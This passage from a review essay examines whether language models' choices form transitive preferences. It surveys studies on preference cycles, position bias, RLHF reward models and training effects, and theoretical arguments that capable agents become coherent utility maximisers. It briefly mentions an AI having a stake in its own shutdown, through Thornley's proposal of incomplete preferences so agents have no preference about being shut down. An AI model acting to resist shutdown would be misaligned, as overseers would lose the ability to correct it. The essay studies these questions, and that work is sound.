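| Each pair in both orders, with the answers averaged | Indifference between all the options |

Position bias can create cycles or hide the lack of a ranking. One remedy is to add a number α to the score model, so that the log odds of choosing the first option are u(first) − u(second) + α. The scores u then describe what the language model favours apart from position.

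### Cycles and capability

Much of the recent research builds on *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether a utility function could represent models' choices between descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. A utility function fitted the choices well, and Mazeika and colleagues found that the choices became more coherent as models became more capable. One of their measures of coherence was the probability that three options form a cycle. They concluded that models develop value systems that their developers did not program.

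Their models only had to say which outcome they preferred. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), 20 models from ten companies each had to name the task they preferred and then start on it. In one experiment, the options were questions in ten categories, such as relationship advice and explanations of concepts. In another, they were work tasks from nine sectors of the economy. The researchers cut off the answers to work tasks after 300 tokens to save money, but the models had no information about this limit when they chose.

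More capable models had fewer preference cycles among the questions. The correlation between a model's score on a general capability index and its rate of cycles was −0.67, and the trend for work tasks was similar. Each model's rate for the questions is fairly precise because it is based on 2,400 triples, drawn from 20 groups of ten questions.

But capable models also had stronger preferences, which could explain part of the trend. Two models could have the same underlying ranking, but one that picks the higher-ranked option 60% of the time will depart from that ranking by chance more often than one that picks it 95% of the time. Wang and colleagues counted cycles in individual answers, so they could not distinguish lasting cycles from those produced by chance.

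#### The effect of position bias

Wang and colleagues removed position bias from their preference scores but not from their counts of cycles. On work tasks, putting an option first multiplied the odds that Meta's Llama 3.3 70B would choose it by 257, compared with the odds based on its content alone. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 strongly favoured whichever task came second. Because the order was random, biases like these make a model's choices closer to random.

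When the researchers excluded models that would choose the option in one position at least 76% of the time when both options were equally attractive, the correlation for questions weakened slightly, to −0.60. The correlation for work tasks weakened to −0.25 and was no longer significant (p = 0.42).

This doesn't show that position bias alone explains the trend for work tasks. Only 13 models were left, and a 95% confidence interval around −0.25 runs from about −0.70 to 0.35. Six of the seven excluded models were in the less capable half of the sample, so the remaining models covered a narrower range of capability, which makes a trend harder to detect.

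Wang and colleagues prefer the result for all 20 models because they consider cycles incoherent whatever causes them. Their choice is reasonable for judging whether a trader could exploit the model, but less helpful for learning how the model ranks the tasks, because a cycle caused by position gives no information about the ranking.

#### Choices between investments

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested twelve models on choices between investments. In a typical question, the models chose between an expected return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10% and a return of 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. They had to answer with a single token. Their preferences were perfectly or nearly perfectly transitive.

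Their measure uses only triples in which the model prefers A to B and B to C, or C to B and B to A, and checks whether its choice between A and C agrees with those preferences. Choosing by coin toss would score 50% on this measure, compared with 75% if all triples were counted, so a nearly perfect score is far above chance.

The task may also make it easy to choose transitively. The investments differ in only two numbers, and a model that always trades return against risk at the same rate cannot produce a cycle. But Tversky's gambles also differed in only two ways, and some people chose in cycles because they ignored small differences. The models' scores give little sign that the models did the same.

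Their choices were less consistent in other ways. Two labels for the same investment should each get half the probability, but models often favoured one label. Adding a third investment with a lower return and more risk than the other two could also change the odds between those two. According to Buchanan and Foster, the ranking mostly stays the same while the strength of each preference varies, so the choice changes only when a model is nearly indifferent.

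A language model's preferences cannot be cyclic within a single question, because the model gives every possible answer a number, and those numbers rank the options transitively. A model that has A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A across three separate questions will therefore still produce some ordering when it sees all three options together. This resembles Levy's point about Mr. S, that preferences between pairs need not determine what someone prefers when all the options are available.

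### Judgements about which wrong is worse

Wasson and colleagues found much less order when they tested five models on moral judgements. Each model read two short descriptions of wrongdoing and picked the one that was morally worse. The descriptions came in six sets, which ranged from the most serious wrongs to the least. Each set had seven descriptions, one for each moral principle, which made 21 pairs. The researchers showed every pair in both orders and analysed the two orders separately, which made 12 tests per model and 60 in total.

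They read the choice probabilities directly and compared each set of 21 with three standards:

- A weak ordering: some ranking agrees with the model's more probable choice in every pair (weak stochastic transitivity).
- A firm ordering: the model follows some ranking with a probability of at least 90% in every pair.
- A mixture: the probabilities could come from drawing a transitive ranking at random for each choice.

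| Model | Weak ordering | Firm ordering | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 36 of 60 | 8 | 13 |

Of the 60 sets, 36 produced weak orderings, far more than expected by chance. Seven options can form 2,097,152 patterns of choice, of which only 5,040 (0.24%) are transitive, so random choices would almost never be transitive. But the other 24 sets each contained at least one cycle, and most of the 36 orderings included pairs for which the model's choice was far from certain.

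#### Reversing the order

A ranking of wrongs should not depend on which one the model reads first. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and set, reversing the order changed the model's ranking or its cycles.

Some of these changes were trivial. In the first set, GPT-5.2 only swapped two neighbouring principles, sanctity and authority. Others were nearly complete reversals. Llama 4's two rankings of the fifth set differed on 20 of the 21 pairs, and Grok's rankings of the fourth set differed on 18. This is close to how a model would behave if it chose by position alone, because reversing the order would then flip every choice. If the researchers had used only one order, either of Llama 4's rankings would have looked like a transitive set of moral judgements.

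The order in which someone describes two wrongs makes neither of them worse, so Broome's rule for dividing outcomes counts each wrong as a single option. We therefore can't make such choices transitive by treating "whipping a pony, shown first" and "whipping a pony, shown second" as different options, and the model's judgements are inconsistent.

In the second set, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek both had a cycle among the same three wrongs, and each model's cycle was the same in both orders, so position does not explain every failure. The three wrongs were an official interrupting a mayor's speech, a boy telling a woman that she looks like her overweight bulldog, and a former US general saying publicly that he would never buy an American product. These cycles are among the best evidence for a lasting cycle in a language model, though they involve only one group of three wrongs.

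#### Why few sets fitted a mixture

Only 13 sets met the mixture-of-rankings standard, because a mixture must match the exact probabilities of the model's choices. If a model picks A over B 99% of the time and B over C 99% of the time, the triangle inequality requires it to pick A over C at least 98% of the time. A model that picks A over C 95% of the time fails the test even though it has a clear ranking. One of the two versions of Llama 4's third set met the firm standard but not the mixture standard.

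In experiments on people, a difference of three percentage points would be well within sampling error. Wasson and colleagues read the probabilities directly, so sampling error can't explain such a difference in their results. The low number of mixtures is therefore hard to compare with the results for people. It also doesn't show that a single ranking explains the models better than several, because the weak standard depends only on which choice is more probable.

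### How averaging can create an ordering

Researchers often average a model's answers across questions, wordings and orders before they look for a ranking. Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets in this way, and four of the five models then had a weak ordering and also fitted a mixture. All four ranked physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad, as most people do. Yet before averaging, Gemini had not fitted a mixture in any of its 12 sets.

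A small example shows how this can happen. The percentages are how often a model picks the first option in each pair.

| | A over B | B over C | A over C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 90% | 90% | 40% | A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A |
| Set 2 | 30% | 40% | 80% | A ≻ C ≻ B ≻ A |
| Average | 60% | 65% | 60% | A ≻ B ≻ C |

Each set is a cycle and violates the triangle inequality. The cycles run in opposite directions, so they partly cancel when averaged, and the result is a transitive ranking that fits a mixture. Wasson and colleagues call this an aggregation artefact.

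If two sets of probabilities each fit a mixture of rankings, their average does too, because we can reproduce it by drawing from each mixture half the time. Averaging can also make probabilities fit a mixture when they didn't before. Under the weak standard, however, averaging can also turn transitive rankings into a cycle, as with Condorcet's three voters.

The average rankings of Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok matched none of their individual sets. Wasson and colleagues say the same of GPT-5.2, but their detailed results show that it had exactly its average ranking in the fourth set, in both orders. For Grok and DeepSeek, swapping just two neighbouring items in the average ranking gives a ranking that the model had shown, so the artefact is clearest for Gemini.

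If a model had one ranking and the wording of each question disturbed it slightly, averaging would reduce the disturbance and reveal the ranking. But the six sets describe different acts. Someone could reasonably think that throwing a cat across a room is worse than criticising your employer, and also that a smaller cruelty is not worse than a greater disloyalty. The common ranking may also reflect how serious the examples were, since in every set people had rated the act of physical harm as more serious than the act of disloyalty.

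### Several orderings in one model

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, propose that models seem intransitive because their answers come from different rankings on different occasions, and averaging the answers hides those rankings. A model learns from text by millions of authors who disagree, and developers then adjust it using feedback from many people. It might therefore contain several consistent points of view, which Chawla and colleagues call a "parliament of thoughts".

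They tested seven models whose internal parameters are public. In each of four tasks, a model compared every pair of 50 items and answered one of these questions:

- Which joke is funnier?
- Which of two people should a runaway car kill?
- Which US city has more people?
- Which radioactive isotope has the longer half-life?

They used four wordings of the instructions, showed each pair in both orders, and labelled the options with random letters.

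One model, GPT-OSS 20B, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. To find out whether such inconsistencies were just noise, the researchers measured how far choice probabilities fell short of strong stochastic transitivity. They compared this shortfall with what they would expect if choices came from one score per item plus random variation.

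The shortfall was larger than expected for nearly every model and task, even within a single wording and order. The excess varied widely, averaging about nine percentage points for OLMo 3 on the runaway car but only about 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 on city populations.

#### What the test rules out

Chawla and colleagues write that all random utility models satisfy the strong condition. That is correct under their definition, in which each item has a single score and independent noise with the same distribution for every item. Many economists use the term more broadly, for any random draw of utilities. If those utilities are correlated, the choices may violate even the weak condition, as with Jim's advisor.

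The test also cannot rule out a single ranking, because a language model that has one can violate the strong condition if some pairs are harder for it to compare than others. The result still counts against the usual score models, including the kind that Mazeika and colleagues used.

#### Fitting more than one ordering

To look for several orderings directly, Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry models. For each choice, the mixture selects ordering k with probability πₖ. It then tosses a coin with probability αₖ, and otherwise chooses by that ordering's scores:

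P(A,B) = Σₖ πₖ [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) σ(uₖ(A) − uₖ(B))]

Here σ is the function that turns a difference in scores into a Bradley–Terry probability. For example, suppose there are no coin tosses, and the model picks A 90% of the time under one ordering, which has a weight of 60%, and 20% of the time under the other, which has a weight of 40%. Overall, the model then picks A 62% of the time.

The researchers found more than one substantial ordering in 19 of the 28 combinations of model and task. Four of these 19 fits did not converge properly. In a few others, the estimated number of orderings was close to the maximum of five, and the method was unreliable with five orderings when the researchers tested it on simulated data. By contrast, one ordering was enough to describe the answers Google's Gemma 4 31B gave about the runaway car. That ordering favored protecting children and pregnant women and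 resembled the most common pattern in human answers, which accounted for 59% of them.

More parameters always fit existing data better, so the researchers also tested predictions. They left out a fifth of the pairs, fitted both the mixture and a single ordering to the rest, and predicted the missing choices. In most cases the mixture did at least as well as the single ordering. It helped most with half-lives and the runaway car. The gains for jokes and cities were small or absent, even though the method had found several orderings for many language models on those tasks too, so some of those extra orderings may not be real.

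#### Errors about facts

Models also gave inconsistent answers about city populations and half-lives, even though these have correct answers. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third of the 50 cities, almost level with New York, in the two orderings that together had 41% of the weight. It ranked Denver 41st in the ordering with the most weight. Denver is actually 19th. Triples that included Denver violated the strong condition 13.8% of the time, compared with 5.7% for all triples.

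Chawla and colleagues attribute this model's answers about the size of Denver to "structured confusion" rather than two sets of values, whereas they think several values explain the moral choices. But the statistical pattern is the same in both cases. A model that is unsure how to compare an athlete and an executive could produce the same pattern as one that contains two moral outlooks, so finding several orderings is not enough to show that a model has several values. The researchers acknowledge that they have no independent evidence for the orderings, and suggest looking for it in models' written reasoning or internal activity.

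The orderings might also belong to different situations. The mixture model doesn't account for which wording or order produced an answer. If a language model ranks jokes one way when told that it is a comedian and another way otherwise, the method could find two orderings even though the language model has only one in each situation.

#### Why the two mixture tests disagree

Chawla and colleagues favour several orderings over one, while Wasson and colleagues found that few sets fitted a mixture. Their findings differ partly because they tested different models on different questions, but mainly because they tested mixtures in different ways. Wasson and colleagues asked whether any mixture of the 5,040 possible rankings exactly reproduces the probabilities for one set in one order. Chawla and colleagues combined answers from all wordings and orders, and asked whether up to five noisy orderings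 predict choices better than one.

Every set of probabilities that the second model can produce would pass the first test. A Bradley–Terry model is a mixture of rankings, because each draw of the noise puts the options in some order. Choosing by coin toss also fits a mixture, in which every ranking is equally likely. The results are compatible because several orderings can predict a language model's choices better than one without reproducing them exactly. Chawla and colleagues did not compare their mixture with a model that allows lasting cycles or makes some pairs harder than others, so one of those might predict the choices better.

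### Preferences that do not act as incentives

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether language models work harder to bring about outcomes they prefer, as people often do. They asked seven models to choose between outcomes in four areas, such as saving the lives of people from different countries or adopting different policies. For each model and area, they fitted one score per outcome. The scores predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% in every case.

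This is strong evidence of an ordering within each area, since no set of scores can match every choice in a cycle.

The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. Each model was told that the task was a competition and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking, and in the other it came from the bottom third. Panels of three other language models compared the entries from the two versions without knowing which outcome was tied to each.

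If the preferences worked as incentives, the entries written for favoured outcomes should have been better. The judges chose them 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement.

The writing could have been better, and the judges could tell when it was, as other changes to the instructions showed.

| Difference between the instructions | How often judges chose the first version |
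|---|---|
| Favoured outcome, or disfavoured outcome | 51.2% |
| Appeal to try hard, or no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, or no outcome | 40.5% |

The last comparison also shows that the outcome affected the models' work, since they wrote worse entries when winning would fund something harmful. But the researchers chose harmful outcomes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, so this effect might not come from the models' own rankings.

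These rankings could still be called preferences, since people often behave in the same way. Someone may sincerely prefer that a charity save a thousand lives in one country rather than another, and still write equally good essays for either cause. The model may also treat the sponsor's promise as fiction, since nothing happens when it wins. In the experiment, the rankings did not affect the quality of the models' work, but they could still affect other behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences showed in their donation advice and refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

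Whether the rankings count as preferences depends on what we mean by a preference. Samuelson treats a preference as a pattern in choices, and many models choose in fairly orderly patterns between outcomes, questions or investments. Wang and colleagues similarly use the word for a disposition to choose one thing over another, and when their models chose a task, they did start on it. A model can have preferences in either sense without wanting anything.

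If a preference is a judgement about the options, the content of the options must also explain the choice. Wasson and colleagues point out that an ordering cannot establish this. A model that always picked the longer description would rank wrongs transitively without judging any of them. When a model's ranking of wrongs reverses because the experimenter swapped the order of the options, its choices are poor evidence that it judges one wrong to be worse than another.

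On a third view, a preference is a state that also guides what someone does in other situations. For example, a person's preference for country life might affect which jobs they apply for and how hard they look for a house. Showing that a model has such a state requires evidence from outside the choices used to measure its ranking. Zhou and Ackerman found that, for the outcomes they tested, a ranking that predicted 94% of a model's choices did not predict how well the model wrote.

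## What training and deliberation do to an artificial agent's preferences

Developers shape a language model's choices partly by training it on other people's preferences. Once a model has learned to predict text, they usually continue with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same request. People, or other language models, compare the answers in pairs and pick the better one.
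2. The developers fit a reward model, a separate program that gives each answer a score, so that the answers raters picked tend to score higher.
3. They adjust the language model to write answers that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

Developers collect comparisons because they are easier to obtain than numerical ratings and, according to *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026), often more reliable.

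The usual reward model is a Bradley–Terry model, which, like a utility function, cannot represent cyclic preferences. To predict that most raters pick A over B, B over C and C over A, it would have to give A a higher score than A's own score.

### How a reward model averages a cycle away

The majority preferences of a group of raters can form a cycle even if each rater's own preferences are transitive. The tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example in which three raters rank three answers the same way as Condorcet's voters, so two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

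If the raters compare every pair equally often, each answer wins half its comparisons, and the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are equal. The reward model then predicts that raters will split evenly on every pair, although they split two to one. Training the language model on these scores does not favour any of the three answers. The scores would be the same if every rater had been indifferent, so they don't show whether the raters disagreed or had no preference.

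The outcome is worse if some pairs come up more often than others. Suppose the raters compare A and B ten times as often as either of the other pairs. The best-fitting scores then rank the answers A ≻ C ≻ B, which contradicts the majority on two of the three pairs. The language model would learn to favour A because the developers asked raters to compare A and B most often.

### Preference models that keep the cycle

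A Bradley–Terry model in effect places answers along a line. Placing them around a circle makes a cycle possible. For example, the score of X against Y could be the sine of the anticlockwise angle from X to Y, converted to a probability as in the Bradley–Terry model. With A at 0°, B at 120° and C at 240°, A is more likely than not to be preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

| Comparison | Angle | Score | Probability that the first answer wins |
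|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 120° | 0.866 | 0.70 |
| B against C | 120° | 0.866 | 0.70 |
| C against A | 120° | 0.866 | 0.70 |

The last row is possible because rotating another 120° from C leads back to A. Reversing a pair changes the sign of the sine, so B beats A with probability 0.30.

This is the simplest case of the general preference model, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula. The model represents each answer as a list of numbers v and scores one answer against another as vᵀWv′, where W is a table of numbers chosen so that swapping the answers reverses the score's sign. Some earlier models could also represent cycles, but they had to read both answers together. To compare 100 answers with one another, such a model must process 4,950 pairs, whereas the general preference model only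 has to compute 100 lists.

Huang and colleagues found that this approach can fail to represent an answer that beats all the others. On the circle, an answer beats only those in the half-circle ahead of it, and no half-circle contains A, B and C. A fourth answer, D, therefore cannot beat all three, however good it is. Longer lists of numbers can represent some such winners, but they prove that for any fixed length there is a cycle whose members cannot all be beaten by a single answer.

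They solve this by adding an ordinary Bradley–Terry score to the circular one. If D's ordinary score is 2 higher than the others', its total score against each of them is at least 1, because the circular part is never below −1. D then beats every other answer at least 73% of the time, while A, B and C still beat one another in a cycle.

On RewardBench 2, a test of how well reward models pick good answers, the combined model improved on both simpler models, by 1.23% in one case. Huang and colleagues emphasise its results on questions with several equally good answers. A gain on those questions is useful but is little evidence that raters' preferences are cyclic.

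### Training towards an answer that nothing beats

Developers can't use a preference model with cycles to tell which answer is best, so they need a different target for training. In 2024, Munos and colleagues proposed one called Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a way of answering that no other way beats more than half the time. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) describes this as a game between two players with the same options, in which one player's gain is the other's loss.

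In the circle example, a system that always gives A loses 70% of the time to one that always gives C. A system that gives A, B and C a third of the time each does better. Against C, it wins 30% of the time with A, 70% with B and 50% with C, which averages to 50%. The same holds against A and B, so no rival can beat it more than half the time. This is the equal lottery that Fishburn recommended to a person with cyclic preferences. If an answer such as D beats all the others, the solution is to always give D.

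Later methods approach this target by having a system compete against its own answers. Huang and colleagues' 2026 version starts with the transitive part of the preferences and gradually adds the cyclic part. Its best result was a 44.75% win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares a system's answers with those of a reference system. This was higher than an earlier self-play method achieved with either simpler preference model. But the new method changed both the preference model and the training schedule, so the gain may not come from representing cycles.

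A system trained on cyclic preferences need not have cyclic preferences itself. It may instead choose A, B and C with equal frequency, which treats them as tied. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, published in March 2026, reports that no study had yet tested whether the choices of systems trained in these ways satisfy the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) or similar conditions.

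### What fine-tuning changes

Buchanan and Foster compared one model's choices between investments before and after fine-tuning, which means further training for a particular purpose. They wanted Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to value an investment with expected return μ and standard deviation σ at

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where a larger β means a stronger aversion to risk. They trained one copy with β = 0.0001 and another with β = 0.0045, adjusting the odds of each choice towards those the formula implied. Then they tested both copies on new choices.

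| | Before training | Target β = 0.0001 | Target β = 0.0045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured β | 0.009 | 0.00009 | 0.00456 |
| Transitivity | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.958 |
| Treats identical options alike | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.987 |
| Ignores a clearly worse third option | 0.920 | 0.948 | 0.800 |

Training mainly changed how the model ranked its options. For example, one investment returns 10% with a standard deviation of 30%, and another returns 8% with a standard deviation of 10%. They are worth 9.9 and 8.0 under the first copy's target, and 5.5 and 7.3 under the second's, so the first copy should choose the riskier investment and the second the safer one. Transitivity was nearly perfect before training, so it could hardly improve. Its drop to 0.958 may mean little, since one intransitive triple out of 24 would produce it.

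The result shows that developers can give a model an ordering by training it directly on a utility function. It does not show what RLHF does, because RLHF rewards good answers rather than consistent choices between options. Chawla and colleagues suggest that feedback from many raters helps give a model several orderings, but they did not compare models before and after this training. Their results also count against the idea that training removes all disagreement, since Gemma 4 31B had one ordering for the runaway car but about three for jokes.

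#### Training for consistency itself

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes penalising inconsistent choices during training. Suppose an agent has $10 to spend on apples and pears. When apples cost $2 and pears $1, it buys four apples and two pears, although two apples and four pears would cost only $8. When the prices are swapped, it buys two apples and four pears, although its earlier purchase would now cost only $8. These purchases violate the Generalised Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP).

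One measure Andrews considers is how far the budgets would have to shrink before the violation disappeared. Here they would have to shrink to 80% of their original size, so the penalty is 0.2. Computing this penalty requires no human judgement about which purchase was better.

The penalty is also zero for an agent that always spends everything on apples, whatever its owner wants. Andrews stresses that a model can satisfy every axiom of rational choice and still have terrible beliefs and goals, so he recommends the penalty only as an addition to other training.

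### What context changes

The same model can choose more or less consistently depending on the text that precedes the question. Andrews reports a 2025 study by Wen in which giving models roles such as "biotechnology expert" or "economist" substantially reduced their compliance with GARP. He recommends testing consistency within one role at a time, since it is unclear why a model's choices as an economist should agree with its choices as a biotechnologist.

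In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) either told a model to act as though it felt an emotion such as fear, or altered its internal activity in a direction associated with that emotion. Both methods modestly reduced a combined score for completeness, transitivity and two other axioms, and stronger versions reduced it more.

The effect on the choices themselves was much larger. In one task, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B chose between a sure sum and a gamble whose average payout was up to 15% higher or lower. Without emotional instructions, it nearly always chose the option with the higher average payout. When told to act afraid, it almost never gambled, and when told to act angry, it sometimes gambled even when the sure sum was worth more. Always taking the sure sum can be perfectly consistent, so the instruction to act afraid changed how the model ranked the options far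 more than it made that ranking inconsistent.

These experiments changed a model's role or mood without giving it arguments for and against a preference, so they are not evidence about whether persuasion makes its preferences more transitive.

### What step-by-step reasoning changes

Tak and colleagues compared models that wrote out their reasoning before answering with models that did not, including the same Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off. In the transitivity test, a model compared three options in pairs and could answer "A", "B" or "Indifferent". One set of options was telling a lie that saves a life, staying silent so that someone dies, and telling a truth that causes a death. The models that reasoned complied with the axioms tested more often.

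This is fairly direct evidence that reasoning makes choices more orderly, but the test is lenient. A model that always answers "Indifferent" passes. In the example above, a model that always picks the first option also passes, because of the order in which the pairs appear. A separate completeness test reversed the order of each pair, which would detect a model that always picks the first option.

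The improvement may also come from using a simpler criterion. When Tak and colleagues gave models gambles without saying what to aim for, those that reasoned usually calculated each gamble's average payout and chose the higher one. Ranking gambles by a single number rules out cycles, but it may also change which gambles a model prefers.

A model's written reasoning does not always determine its answer. When asked whether it preferred $20 or $30, Qwen3-4B wrote that an AI cannot receive money and concluded that it should answer "Indifferent", but then it answered $30.

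*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) found a smaller effect on moral questions. It compared five leading models with reasoning on and off, and measured agreement between their verdicts on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Overall agreement was 0.78 in one mode and 0.79 in the other. On the 21 most disputed scenarios, agreement rose from 0.08 to 0.23 with reasoning, but this increase could be due to chance after correcting for the number of comparisons. Reasoning also made three of the five models more consistent in their judgements about different demographic groups, and made none less consistent.

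The amount of reasoning varied from an average of 33 tokens per answer for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen3.5. Agreement between models also doesn't show that their preferences are transitive, since two models could share the same cycle. Wasson and colleagues found cycles in the moral judgements of models with reasoning switched off, so their study doesn't show whether reasoning would remove those cycles.

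### Whether exploitation makes agents coherent

Some theorists expect learning to produce a coherent ordering even if nobody trains for one. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that an advanced AI system would try to make itself rational, because inconsistent preferences waste resources. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, made a related argument in *Coherent Decisions Imply Consistent Utilities*. One of his examples is a person who would pay to swap one pizza for another in a circle. The general argument has three steps:

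- An agent without coherent preferences can end up worse off, by its own standards, than it had to be.
- Training, competition or the agent's own changes to itself will remove habits that cost it resources.
- Sufficiently capable agents will therefore act as though they maximise a utility function.

Some evidence supports the first two steps. Andrews cites Chadwick and colleagues (2025), who observed that traders could use money pumps against language models with intransitive preferences. He also cites Chandak and colleagues (2025), who rewarded models for accurate forecasts. The models' probabilities became harder to exploit with combinations of bets, although nobody had rewarded consistency. This second result supports the idea that learning to do a task well can remove inconsistencies, but it concerns beliefs, which can be checked against the facts in a way that preferences between pizzas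 cannot.

More capable models have preference cycles less often, which also fits the argument but does not show that exploitation was the cause. Even if losses do remove a cycle, they do not determine the resulting ordering, since Mr. S could stop his losses by reversing any one of his preferences.

#### What counts as a loss

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that having a utility function places no limit on behaviour unless we specify what the function assigns value to. Suppose an agent pays a euro to trade A for C, C for B and B for A. We can assign a utility of 1 to the whole history in which it makes exactly these trades, and 0 to every other history. The agent then maximises utility by trading in a circle.

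The lost euro is a waste only if the agent cares about money and what it owns, and not about the trades themselves. Broome faced the same problem with Maurice and Herb. Yudkowsky's argument therefore needs a further premise about what capable agents care about. That premise may be reasonable for an agent that developers train to earn money, but it does not follow from the need for coherence.

#### Which losses the agent will meet

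The philosopher Adam Bales argued in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023) that even if advanced AI will avoid exploitation, this does not show that it will act as though it maximises expected utility. One reason is that an agent can be exploitable in principle without ever being exploited. It might look ahead, refuse to deal with strangers, or never meet a trader who knows its preferences.

Gustafsson could set such cases aside because he was asking only what rationality requires, but a prediction about what training produces depends on which situations arise. As niplav notes, developers usually select programs that perform well in training rather than build a utility function into AI systems. If a preference cycle never lowers performance in training, training does not select against it. Removing the cycle might even make the system worse at something else.

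### Gaps in preferences and sure loss

The philosopher Elliott Thornley made a different objection in *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023). He argued that no theorem shows that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid a sure loss, and that an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid such a loss too. He has also proposed deliberately giving AI agents incomplete preferences, so that they have no preference about when people shut them down.

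Suppose an agent prefers an apple and a penny to an apple alone, but has no preference between an orange and either of these. It starts with the apple and the penny. A trader offers the orange in exchange, and the agent may accept, since it does not prefer what it has. The trader then offers the apple alone for the orange, and the agent may accept again, which leaves it a penny poorer. Its preferences permitted both trades but, unlike cyclic preferences, did not require them.

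Thornley's solution is a rule that the agent must never choose an option worse than one it earlier turned down. After giving up the apple and the penny, the agent may not take the apple alone, so it keeps the orange.

The rule never makes the agent choose against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive and it can always keep what it has. If the agent prefers a new option to its current one, the new option can't be worse than something the agent turned down earlier. Otherwise the current option would be worse than that rejected option too, and the rule would already have excluded the current option.

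Suppose instead that an agent has the cyclic preferences A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A and has swapped A for C. The rule forbids it to accept B, which it ranks below A, even though it prefers B to C. It can avoid the loss only by choosing against its current preference, which Gustafsson considers irrational.

#### What the rule costs

The agent's choices depend on what it has turned down, so it has to remember those options. An agent that started with the orange may accept the apple, while one that gave up the apple and the penny may not, even though they have the same preferences and the same options. Gustafsson would call the lost penny a sunk cost. A defender can reply that the agent's preferences permit either option, so it isn't irrational for the agent to base its choice on the past.

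The rule also gives no guidance after some kinds of bad luck. Suppose the orange rots, and the agent prefers the apple to a rotten orange. Both options are worse than the apple plus a penny, which the agent turned down, so the rule forbids both. The agent needs another rule for such cases.

Simpler policies also have drawbacks. Niplav mentions an agent that picks at random when it has no preference. If it accepts each of the trader's offers half the time, it loses the penny a quarter of the time. An agent could instead keep what it has unless offered something better. This prevents the loss, but an agent that starts with only the apple would refuse the orange, even if it could later trade the orange for an apple and a penny.

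Avoiding sure loss is also not enough to do well. Imagine an agent that cares about speed and safety but has no view on how to trade one off against the other. It will face one of two equally likely proposals.

| | Change in speed | Change in safety |
|---|---|---|
| First proposal | +10 | −1 |
| Second proposal | −1 | +10 |
| Average if it would accept either | +4.5 | +4.5 |
| Average if it would refuse either | 0 | 0 |

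The agent has no preference about either proposal by itself, and Thornley's rule lets it refuse both. But before it knows which proposal it will face, it prefers to plan on accepting whichever one comes, because that plan is better on average for both speed and safety. It can follow the plan without going against any of its preferences.

Training that rewards both speed and safety would favour agents that follow such a plan, even if no trader tried to exploit them. These agents would act as though they had an exchange rate between the two. But they would make the same choices at any rate where one point of either is worth less than ten points of the other, so this training would not determine a single preference ordering.
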